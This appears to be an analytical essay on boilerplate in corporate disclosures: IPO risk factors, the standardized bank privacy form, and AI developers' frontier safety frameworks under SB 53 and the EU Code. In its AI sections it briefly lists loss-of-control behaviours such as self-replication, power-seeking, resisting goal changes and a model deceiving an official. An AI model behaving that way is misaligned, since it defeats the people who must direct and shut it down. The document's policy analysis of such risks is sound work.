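Even if general wording helps in court, its drawbacks may outweigh that benefit. McClane (2019), in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, studied 2,751 companies that went public between 1996 and 2015, using software to measure how much of their text matched that of other recent deals. Olshan's *Eye-Opening Study on the Use of Boilerplate in IPO Prospectuses* reports that on average 47 percent of a prospectus, the document offering the shares for sale, matched other recent deals in the industry. For risk factors, the figure was 32 percent.

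Companies with 10 percent more boilerplate paid about $65,000 less in legal fees on average. But they also underpriced their shares, giving up as much as $5 million to $6 million. The usual explanation is that investors who know little about a company want a discount. Boilerplate didn't speed up the deal or reduce SEC scrutiny, and 10 percent more of it in some sections was associated with a 1.5 to 4 percent higher chance of a securities fraud suit.

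The furniture retailer Wayfair is one of McClane's examples. Half of its risk factors contained language from other companies' recent deals. Its prospectus warned of competition from "furniture stores, big box retailers, department stores" and others, but didn't name Overstock.com, which had a similar business. When analysts pointed out the omission several months later, Wayfair's shares fell by more than 11 percent in a day, and investors sued. A judge dismissed the suit in 2016.

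McClane's finding about lawsuits can be consistent with the court rulings, because a company can be more likely to be sued and also more likely to win, as Wayfair did. The settings also differ. Companies going public don't have the 1995 safe harbor, so the legal benefit of general wording should be smaller for them.

McClane's preferred explanation for why a company would accept a cost of millions to save $65,000 is that boilerplate lets the company and its advisers investigate less, or keep something sensitive to themselves. The lower share price compensates investors for knowing less. That is plausible, but some of the discount may have another cause. A young company with an unproven product may have little to put in its prospectus except general warnings, and investors would want a lower price from such a company however well it wrote the prospectus.

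### Copied paragraphs can still be informative

Other research suggests that investors can learn something useful from risk factors. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) examined Item 1A from 2005 to 2008, just after it became compulsory. According to Nelson and Pritchard's summary, companies with longer risk factors later had more volatile shares, which also moved more strongly with the overall market.

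This is compatible with widespread copying, because a company can copy every sentence and still choose which paragraphs to include. Suppose 80 of 200 manufacturers depend on a single supplier, and every manufacturer that mentions this risk uses the same paragraph. If 60 of those 80 include it, and so do 24 of the other 120, a manufacturer with the paragraph has a 60 / 84, or 71 percent, chance of depending on a single supplier. Seeing the paragraph therefore raises a reader's estimate from 40 percent to 71 percent, even though the wording is the same in every report that includes it.

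Firms can also destroy this information by including the paragraph for fear of leaving something out. If 76 of the dependent manufacturers and 96 of the others include it to be safe, the chance that a manufacturer with the paragraph is dependent falls to 76 / 172, or 44 percent. Something like this may have happened since the period that Campbell and colleagues studied. According to Cazier and colleagues, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2018) found that share prices had come to respond less to unexpected risk factors. Loughran and McDonald (2020), in *Management Disclosure of Risk Factors and COVID-19*, found that risk factors in annual reports from before 2020 did not indicate which industries the pandemic would hit.

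Changes to a disclosure can be more informative than its full text. If a company repeats the same paragraph for six years and then rewrites it, something has probably happened. Smelcer, Tucker and Xia (2023) found that mutual funds, taken together, adjust their risk disclosures in predictable ways when outside events change. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* draws on 23,828 fund prospectuses from 2011 to 2022 to argue that standard wording is useful because it makes changes easier to notice. The argument depends on companies changing the wording when their facts change, which many failed to do with Covid-19.

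Even a real change can be hard to interpret if the new text is vague. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had lower share returns afterwards than companies that didn't. Investors seem to have underreacted to the updates when they appeared, mostly when an update was important but didn't specify how the risk would affect the business, and analysts underreacted too.

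Nelson and Pritchard make the best case for legal pressure. They compared companies at high and low risk of a securities fraud suit, using annual reports from 1996 to 2010. Before the SEC's 2005 rule, the high-risk companies wrote more about their risks, revised the text more from year to year and used more readable language. Their risk factors were also more informative about how volatile their shares would be. After the rule, the low-risk companies improved on length, revision and readability, and the two groups' text no longer differed in how informative it was, though the high-risk companies still wrote more.

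Fear of lawsuits apparently improved disclosure in Nelson and Pritchard's study, whereas Cazier and colleagues found that courts are more lenient towards vague text. But Nelson and Pritchard didn't measure how specific the text was, and they counted length as a sign of quality. A company afraid of a lawsuit could revise a long, readable list of risks every year and still not name its chip maker. Nelson and Pritchard's results do show that requiring disclosure can improve it at companies that previously had little reason to make the effort, even if much of the wording is standard.

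### Writing for software that counts words

Investors increasingly use software to read company reports, and some of the word lists it uses are public. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Older general-purpose lists worked badly on company reports because they included ordinary accounting terms, such as "liability", as negative words.

Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, tested whether companies responded. They used the SEC's download records to estimate how often software, rather than people, fetched each company's reports. After the list came out, companies with many software downloads used its words less relative to the negative words in an older Harvard list. If their business had just been going better, they should have cut back on both.

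This is one of the cleaner tests of the effect of publishing a list, because the publication date is known and the older list provides a comparison. The test covers whole reports, not just risk factors, and concerns words to avoid that nobody had approved or forbidden. To adjust its wording, a company only had to know how readers would score its text.

### AI risks in annual reports

AI is another new risk that many companies have recently had to describe. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in the 2024 reports. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, but mentions of cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI were increasing. Many of the disclosures were generic or lacked detail on what the company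 was doing about the risk.

A count of mentions can't show how much of this growth is imitation. Many companies started using AI in these years, and those that didn't may have faced competitors that did. But a company that saw the warning in every competitor's report also had good reason to add it, whatever its own situation.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in annual reports, treats a statement as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in the report of any other company that mentions adopting AI. One example is "We recognise AI as an emerging risk and have established governance frameworks." A disclosure rates higher if it names a particular risk or regulation, and the study also looks for a concrete response, such as a commitment, budget or timeline. Like any search for vague wording, this test would miss invented details such as Cedar's.

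### Would companies write less if silence were safe?

The SEC has tried to shorten risk factors by changing their format. Since 2020, companies have had to put generic risks under a separate heading, "General Risk Factors", as Deloitte (2021) explains, and add a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes repeated reviews of large companies' reports, most covering about 440 companies. The reviews from 2021 to 2023 found that risk factor sections kept getting longer. According to Global Relay, SEC chairman Paul Atkins complained that companies chose "to keep their lengthy disclosures and add a summary on top of it". Neither change reduced the legal risk of leaving something out.

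In February 2026 Atkins proposed to address that risk. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes his argument that companies could focus on their more distinctive risks if they didn't have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency" to protect themselves from lawsuits. Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* describes two of his ideas. One is a published list of risks that affect most companies, such as natural disasters. A company could refer to the list and add to it where necessary. The other is a new safe harbor, under which failing to disclose the impact of a widely publicized event that is likely to affect most companies would not count as a material omission.

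The proposed safe harbor fits the court evidence fairly well. If companies write long lists because judges penalize omissions, then protecting some omissions should shorten the lists. The safe harbor would do less to make the remaining text specific, because a broad warning about Alder's suppliers would still cover more than a narrow one.

The US Chamber of Commerce supports the safe harbor. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, objected that when a risk is common to many industries, investors most need to know how each company is exposed and what it plans to do. For example, a war that disrupts shipping would affect most manufacturers, but it would be far worse for Alder if all its chips came through one port. Investors would already know about the war, but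 only Alder could tell them about the port, and the safe harbor might let it leave that out.

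## Standard forms, where identical wording is the aim

Regulators want American banks' privacy notices to share most of their words, whereas a reader has some reason to worry when two companies' annual reports contain the same paragraph about supply risks. In 2009 eight federal agencies published a standard form for privacy notices, with a safe harbor for institutions that use it. Most banks and credit unions adopted it, so their notices are a good test of whether matching a template is a fault in itself.

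### What banks wrote before the form

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information and let them opt out of some kinds of sharing. Institutions had to send their first notices by July 2001. They could use their own words or the regulators' sample clauses, which generally carried a safe harbor. Hochhauser (2001) found in *Lost in the Fine Print* that 60 early notices were written at a third- or fourth-year college reading level. Readers also struggled to compare notices from institutions with identical practices, according to the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009).

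The agencies tested possible replacements on about 1,000 people in five shopping malls in 2008. Participants compared imaginary banks. Mars Bank shared little customer information, Mercury Bank shared more, and Neptune Bank shared the most, even when customers had opted out of everything they could. Each bank's notice came in four versions: a table, the same content in prose, a notice typical of the time, and one made entirely of sample clauses.

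The table did best overall, although people's understanding was limited with every version. The sample clauses did about as well as the table on simple tasks, probably because they were short. But people who read them were more likely to choose the bank that shared more, because it offered an opt-out. They apparently didn't realize that a bank might offer no opt-out because it shared so little. The agencies ended the safe harbor for the sample clauses after a transition period.

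This test shows that people understand a table better than stock sentences. The banks were imaginary and their notices were accurate by design, so the test cannot show whether real banks will fill in the table correctly.

### What is fixed and what each bank fills in

Every bank that uses the form has the same headings, definitions and order of topics. The title is also the same apart from the bank's name: "What does [name of financial institution] do with your personal information?" The agencies' research had found that the words "privacy policy" put people off reading, because people thought the words meant that the bank didn't share anything.

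The most important part is a table of seven reasons for sharing. Next to each reason, the bank states whether it shares for that reason and whether customers can limit the sharing. CFPB's *Appendix to Part 1016*, the current instructions for the form, requires a yes or no that "accurately reflects" the bank's policies and practices. A bank that shares for any of the last three reasons must by law offer an opt-out.

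The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 60 completed forms for its report *Consumer Privacy* (2020). Affiliates in the table are companies under the same ownership as the bank.

| Reason for sharing | Opt-out required? | Institutions that share, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's everyday business, such as processing payments | No | 60 |
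| The bank's own marketing | No | 52 |
| Joint marketing with other financial companies | No | 43 |
| Affiliates' everyday business, using transaction records | No | 43 |
| Affiliates' everyday business, using information about creditworthiness | Yes | 28 |
| Affiliates' marketing | Yes | 32 |
| Marketing by unrelated companies | Yes | 8 |

Among the 31 institutions with assets of $10 billion or less, 16 shared transaction records with affiliates and 15 didn't. GAO's sample was too small and selective to give national rates, but it shows that banks can use nearly identical documents to report different practices.

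The safe harbor protects a bank's use of the form, but the agencies said that it "does not and cannot extend to" the information the bank inserts. A bank that gives a false answer therefore can't defend it by showing that the rest of the form is correct.

### What software found in thousands of notices

Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Giovanni Leon and Blase Ur of Carnegie Mellon University published a much larger study in 2016. According to their account, quoted in Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies* (2016), they wrote a program that searched Google for the standardized notice of each of the 19,329 institutions on regulators' lists. The program found 6,191 notices and extracted their answers into a database. The Usable Privacy Policy Project presents this work on its website and credits the standard format with enabling the first automated comparison of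 privacy practices across a whole industry.

About 100 institutions, or 2 percent, reported sharing for a reason that legally requires an opt-out but also stated that customers couldn't limit that sharing. In an earlier, smaller analysis, the Carnegie Mellon researchers found 24 notices that didn't comply with the law and contacted the institutions. Some replied that the notice was wrong and that their practices were different.

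The table makes this kind of error easy to find. In any of the last three rows, a "yes" in the sharing column followed by a "no" in the opt-out column is a violation, so a program only has to compare two cells. The comparison doesn't show whether the bank is breaking the law or has just filled in the form badly, but a regulator can use it to decide which banks to call. The form allows other checks too. For example, a bank without affiliates has to say so on the second page, so it contradicts itself if it reports sharing with affiliates on the first page.

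Ordinary, free-text privacy policies are much harder to check than the standard forms. Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, collected policies from 2,069 of the largest US banks. They used software to extract the answers from the standard forms and then corrected the results by hand. For the free-text policies, they had to develop a coding scheme, practice on 98 notices until they agreed with one another, and then label each policy by hand. The form also requires a bank to write "no" for sharing it doesn't do, but free-text policies rarely mention such sharing, so a reader has to guess whether an omission means "no".

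Even a missing row is noticeable in a standard form. Xian and colleagues analyzed 2,002 of the standardized notices, and 1,925 included the row about marketing by unrelated companies, which a bank must include to get the safe harbor. Some of the other 77 notices may not have been using the official form, but a regulator could list them all in minutes. Overall, Xian and colleagues found less non-compliance than Cranor's team had about ten years earlier.

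Among the banks studied that publish other privacy policies alongside the form, 55.2 percent indicated on the form that they didn't share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another document. Both statements can be legally correct, because the form covers personal information connected with financial products, whereas the other policies often cover things like website tracking. But customers are unlikely to know this, and might reasonably take a "no" on the form to cover everything the bank does.

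### Templates for questions and templates for answers

When a template fixes the layout and the questions, readers can compare firms because each one answers the same question in the same place. They can't if the template supplies the answers and every firm uses them. The amount of identical wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a disclosure is informative. Two banks' forms can be mostly identical, and a customer can still learn from the few words that differ which bank shares more customer information.

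The supplier regulator's sample paragraph was a template for an answer. If the regulator had instead printed a form with the question "How often do you score each critical supplier?", Alder could have written "monthly" for its chip makers and "never" for its screw makers. Cedar would have had to write "never" or tell a direct lie, and it would no longer have had approved wording that let it avoid thinking about the question.

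The bank form also contains some ready-made answers. Every bank, even one with careless security, answers the question of how it protects personal information with the same statement that its security measures comply with federal law. Banks may add up to 30 words about their own safeguards, and only those words can distinguish one bank's security from another's.

The form's menus fall somewhere in between. To describe the information it collects, a bank must list Social Security numbers and exactly five items from a menu of 23, such as income and credit history. A bank that collects a dozen of them still lists five, so it may collect items it doesn't list. The published form has five items already printed as examples. GAO found that 12 of the 60 institutions used only the printed examples, and 22 did the same in a similar list of ways they collect information. The examples may well be true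 of those banks, since most banks hold account balances, but keeping them is also the easiest way to fill in the form.

The same distinction applies to the EU's forms for AI models, which also have fixed headings for developers to fill in.

### A question that every bank answers yes

All 60 institutions in GAO's sample reported sharing information for everyday business. The form supplied only the question and firms chose their own answers, yet these answers don't help anyone choose between banks. A standard question makes answers comparable, but the answers are informative only if firms differ on what it covers.

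This doesn't mean that the banks were drafting to the template, because a bank can't process a card payment or obey a court order without giving information to someone else. A bank that shared nothing would have to answer "no", but there probably isn't one. The row is still useful, because small institutions had told the agencies that some customers wanted all sharing to stop. Those customers can learn from it that some sharing is unavoidable, though this is information about banking in general and not about their own bank.

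A unanimous "yes" is more worrying when firms choose it as the safe answer. Some banks told the agencies that they didn't currently share for a given reason but might want to later, and the agencies instructed them to answer "yes". Suppose that, out of 100 banks, 60 share for some reason, 25 don't share but want to keep the option, and 15 have no interest in it. Then 85 banks will answer "yes", and a customer who thinks they all currently share will be wrong about 25 of them, or 29 percent. If the other 15 also decide to keep the option, all 100 will answer "yes" truthfully under the instructions, and nobody will be able to tell from the answers which 60 share. Asking each bank whether it shared last year would still distinguish them.

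How believable an answer is also depends on whether it makes the firm look good. Customers mostly dislike banks sharing their information, so banks have little reason to exaggerate how much they share, and a "yes" from all of them is fairly believable. All 200 manufacturers would also answer "yes" to "Do you manage your suppliers responsibly?", but Cedar would say that whether or not it was true.

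### Cost, fair notice and faster review

Templates also save money, especially for small firms. The agencies expected institutions without permanent compliance staff to be the most likely to use the form, and they offered an online tool for filling it in. They thought banks would need little legal help because there was little to draft. One commenter disagreed, predicting that lawyers at each institution would spend at least 50 hours a year making sure the form matched its practices. The SEC, one of the eight agencies, thought this estimate was too high because institutions already know their own practices.

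That may be true of a small credit union, but a large bank's marketing, lending and website teams may each know only part of the answer. The form usefully saves a bank time on wording, but the bank still needs to take the time to find out what it does. GAO describes a credit union whose notice reported sharing with affiliates, although it had no affiliates. The mistake probably hurt nobody, but it suggests that no one had compared the notice with the facts.

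A second argument is that firms deserve to know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. The form gives that certainty to banks whose practices fit its boxes. Other banks complained that they couldn't give a single answer because their practices varied by product. The agencies told them to make their practices uniform or issue separate notices. A bank that wants to let customers opt out of only some sharing within a category can't use the form, even though the law allows that choice. Officials at one bank told GAO that they limited their changes to the notice because they didn't want to lose the safe harbor, so the safe harbor can discourage banks from adding useful detail.

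The form's questions can become outdated. GAO recommended in 2020 that the CFPB update the form because banks' data sharing had grown considerably since 2009. Adding questions would help, but it would also make the form longer and less like the short table that did well in the shopping mall tests.

Finally, officials can review a standard form faster. The Carnegie Mellon program shows how much faster, but the speed helps only if officials review the forms. GAO found that regulators did not routinely test compliance with the privacy rules from 2014 to 2018, because they considered most institutions low-risk. They oversaw more than 10,000 banks and credit unions in that period and found violations of the main privacy rule, most of them minor, at about 250.

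In one of the more serious violations, an outside company's marketing included some bank customers who had opted out of having their information shared with that company. The bank could have filled in every box on its notice correctly, so a program comparing the boxes would not have found the violation.

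## Frontier safety frameworks and the legal texts they follow

The largest AI developers each write their own frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with making a biological weapon. This gives them much more freedom than American banks, which describe their privacy practices on a form that regulators wrote. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it. Developers can also draft their frameworks to match European and Californian legal texts, which supply some of the topics and definitions.

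### How voluntary promises became law

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No regulator could fine a company for breaking these promises. METR later counted twelve published policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

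The EU's AI Act then made managing such risks a legal duty for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes signing as voluntary but as offering more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the Code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

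Under the Code's safety chapter, each signatory must have a framework that defines measurable risk tiers (levels of model capability that call for particular safeguards) and estimates when the developer will reach a higher tier. The signatory gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Code protects firms less than a safe harbor would.

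California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

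SB 53 lists ten topics, such as how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough. Like the bank form, it sets the questions, but it has no boxes that force a yes or no. One of the topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which gives developers a legal reason to write similar frameworks.

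Letting firms write their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones, as companies do in securities filings. Under a similar law, Alder could be fined for missing one quarter if it had promised to score every supplier quarterly, but it would face hardly any risk if it had promised to do so "at appropriate intervals". A developer may still want to be specific to reassure customers, employees or lawmakers, and the Code's requirement for measurable tiers also discourages vagueness.

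### OpenAI's definitions beside the Code's

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, explicitly as a compliance document. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

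| Risk | Wording the two texts share | What OpenAI's definition changes |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Only a few linking words |
| Cyber offense | "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling" | Drops critical infrastructure as an example |
| Harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion of human" behavior; "undermine democratic processes" | Drops beliefs, high-stakes decision-makers, personalized targeting and fundamental rights; adds influence operations and election interference |
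| Loss of control | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Replaces the Code's list of causes with examples close to SB 53's |

OpenAI's definition is closest to the Code's for CBRN, where it keeps 41 of the Code's 44 words in the same order. For cyber offense, it keeps 41 of 47.

This isn't evidence of bad faith. A definition of a biological attack doesn't describe OpenAI, and readers can compare developers more easily if they all define the term the same way. OpenAI also names the Code as one of the texts the document must satisfy, and cites one of the Code's appendices by number.

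The Code's definition of manipulation mentions high-stakes decision-makers, so it would cover a model that deceives a single finance minister. OpenAI's examples all describe campaigns aimed at the public. Deceiving one minister could still fall under OpenAI's opening words about distorting human behavior, but staff who worked from the examples might not think to test for it.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines wording from the two laws. It starts with the Code's phrase about directing or shutting down a model, then covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The list of crimes matches SB 53, which also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's loss-of-control definition omits those attacks, and its definition of cyber offense is about "enabling" attacks, though its highest cyber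 tier covers a model that plans and carries out attacks by itself.

Later in the document, OpenAI returns to the Code's list of eight possible causes of loss of control. OpenAI's own list is shorter. It leaves out self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed, and it mentions self-improvement twice. The omissions may not affect testing much, since OpenAI's highest tier for this risk includes models that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures.

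### Where "serious injury" went

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by how much harm one incident could do, with a threshold of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in property damage. The corresponding sentence in OpenAI's framework mentions "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" but omits serious injury.

Suppose someone uses a model to attack a water system, killing 10 people, seriously injuring 200 and doing $300 million of damage. The attack would be well above California's threshold but below both numbers in OpenAI's sentence.

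Two other parts of OpenAI's document limit the effect of omitting serious injuries. The sentence introduces its numbers with "including", so they are examples of severe harm and not the whole definition. The document also states that its term "systemic" risk covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, which include serious injuries. In one respect, OpenAI's sentence is broader than the statute, because SB 53 counts only harm from certain kinds of model behavior.

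The change therefore probably doesn't reduce what OpenAI must do by law. It could matter inside the company if employees rely on the short definition without following the cross-reference. Repeating the statute's words would have avoided that risk, and is often the more careful choice for a legal definition.

### Two other developers

Anthropic's announcement of its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, listed cyber offense, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Neither SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk nor the Code's list of four risks uses sabotage as a heading, so that category seems to be Anthropic's own. The announcement doesn't list harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories, including Anthropic, to assess. However, the announcement was mainly about SB 53, the Californian law, which doesn't mention manipulation.

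Anthropic deliberately avoids the statutory wording in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In a footnote, the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". That is a much higher bar than 50 deaths. One of the policy's thresholds concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. It is met when a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need.

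Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework goes further on manipulation than OpenAI's public document. Its third version, published in September 2025, added a capability level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The description is close to the Code's definition, published two months earlier, but the company had also been studying AI persuasion for some time. Whatever its origin, the level shows that a developer can at least write a threshold for this risk.

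The three companies' documents define familiar dangers, such as help with biological weapons, in similar ways. They differ more on which other risks to include and how bad a harm must be to count.

### METR's example and its blank space

Developers also had a complete sample to work from. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated August 13, is written as the framework of an imaginary developer. METR isn't a regulator, so no firm can claim legal protection for following its example. But the text draws mainly on the Code, and METR put it in the public domain as an editable document, so anyone may reuse it.

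Developers could copy some of the example unchanged. It repeats the Code's definition of loss of control word for word, and its list of ways to gather information begins, like the Code's, with web searches, literature reviews and market analyses. Almost any developer could truthfully say that it does these things, so readers learn very little about OpenAI from its framework's mention of literature reviews and market analyses.

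Other parts are much more specific. METR's sample tier for cyber offense describes a model that can solve half of the hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The example lists what the developer must do before building or releasing such a model, including checking the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that the listed safeguards may not be enough.

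For harmful manipulation, METR's example has a note that a developer should define a measurable tier, followed by the placeholder "Risk tier" and an ellipsis. OpenAI's framework doesn't define a manipulation tier either, though it refers to "this risk tier" as subject to further research.

| What the Code asks for | METR's example | OpenAI's public document |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers for CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control | One or two sample tiers for each, some with numbers | Three tiers for each, mostly without numbers |
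| A tier for harmful manipulation | Left blank | None |
| Safeguards for each tier | Listed tier by tier | General safeguards, not assigned to tiers |
| Estimates of when the developer will reach a higher tier | Blanks for percentages and months | None |

The missing manipulation tier is not good evidence that OpenAI used METR's example. The Code defines manipulation without supplying a tier, so anyone working from it would face the same gap. The science is also immature, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's wording on cyber offense suggests that it used the Code rather than METR's example. Its definition includes the Code's examples of how a model could make attacks worse, such as automated vulnerability discovery, but METR's version omits them.

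The Code lets signatories use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks, which include manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to set tiers for manipulation even if the science is immature. It may have done so in the fuller framework that it must give the AI Office. That framework may also include the safeguards for each tier and the time estimates, which the Code requires in the framework but not necessarily in the public summary. The public can't tell whether OpenAI left these items out of its framework or only out of the summary.

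The tiers OpenAI did publish are mostly its own work. In the middle CBRN tier, for example, a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that neither law supplied. But OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and they are hard to measure. The middle one covers a model whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks. METR's sample tier for AI research is easier to test because it specifies how long the tasks would take an expert and how often the model must succeed.

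METR updated the example in November 2025 to also cover SB 53, and added a key showing which passages come from the Code, from SB 53 or from neither. The key lets readers see which sentences a developer would include only because of a law. METR also added that it does not believe the example is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Code requires both, so by METR's own account, a developer that adopted the text unchanged would not meet those requirements.

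### How much the frameworks contain

The nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve developers' safety frameworks on content rather than wording, using 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The median score was 18 percent. SaferAI calculated that a developer matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 54 percent.

Most developers scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. They tended to focus on established categories such as hacking and biological weapons, which the legal texts also use. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them.

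The gap between 18 and 54 percent also suggests that the frameworks differed considerably in what they offered. If the twelve developers had all copied the same text, the best combination would score no higher than each framework alone. Suppose two frameworks each meet 2 of 10 criteria. Combining them gives 20 percent if they meet the same 2, but 40 percent if they meet different ones. The gap probably exaggerates the difference, because picking the highest of twelve grades for each criterion also selects grades that were too generous.

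The scores also depend on SaferAI's criteria, which another group might weigh differently. An aircraft maker can set a numerical limit on accidents partly because it has decades of accident records, while AI developers have very little comparable data on catastrophes. A low score for not setting such limits may partly reflect how new the field is.

SaferAI also graded developers' writing rather than their practices. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little would get a low score. A developer like Cedar could get 54 percent by copying the best passages from its competitors, so higher scores next year would be good news only if practices had changed too.

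### One document for the law and another for the company

Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep a voluntary safety policy alongside the document they wrote for regulators. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal document, it said that its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The legal document applies the relevant parts of the framework to "specific regulatory obligations". According to that document, the framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the legal definitions, doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used.

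Anthropic gives similar reasons. Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. Anthropic writes in the policy that it wants to keep the document focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risks and not "expand it to address every obligation we face".

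A company has sensible reasons to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. A safety team may need to change a test within weeks, and a voluntary policy can use whatever categories the team finds most useful. If the company had only one document, its lawyers might remove any commitment ambitious enough that the company might break it. With two, most of the pressure to match official wording falls on the legal document, which could keep the voluntary policy from being written to fit the template.

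The drawback is that California's duty to comply applies to the framework a developer publishes under SB 53. Suppose Alder has a detailed purchasing manual but files a short, general paragraph with its regulator. If only the paragraph binds it, Alder can ignore the manual without breaking its duty. In the same way, a developer could keep its most demanding promises in its voluntary policy and use more flexible wording in the legal framework. SB 53 separately bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban doesn't require the developer to keep every voluntary promise.

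Anthropic's recent changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy show how much freedom a voluntary policy leaves a company. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

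That argument may be right, and Anthropic published the change. But Anthropic had earlier welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. The law does this only for commitments in the legal document, by requiring developers who materially change that document to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Having two documents can also make it harder to see how a company works. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, in collaboration with other teams. Lawyers are the right people to check whether a document meets a statute, but they don't run the tests. If the safety team uses the Preparedness Framework for every decision, the company's practices could change while the legal document stays the same. Readers would want to see the reports on individual models use the legal framework's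 categories.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times since publishing its legal framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation on September 14. It covers a preview of GPT-5.6 released in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group argues that these releases broke the law because their system cards, the long safety reports that accompany new models, assigned no risk tiers and had no sections matching the legal framework's four categories.

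The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are," but that a company has to follow its rules once it has set them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it was complying with the law. It pointed to its published evaluations and repeated that the Preparedness Framework is its foundation, and that the legal framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

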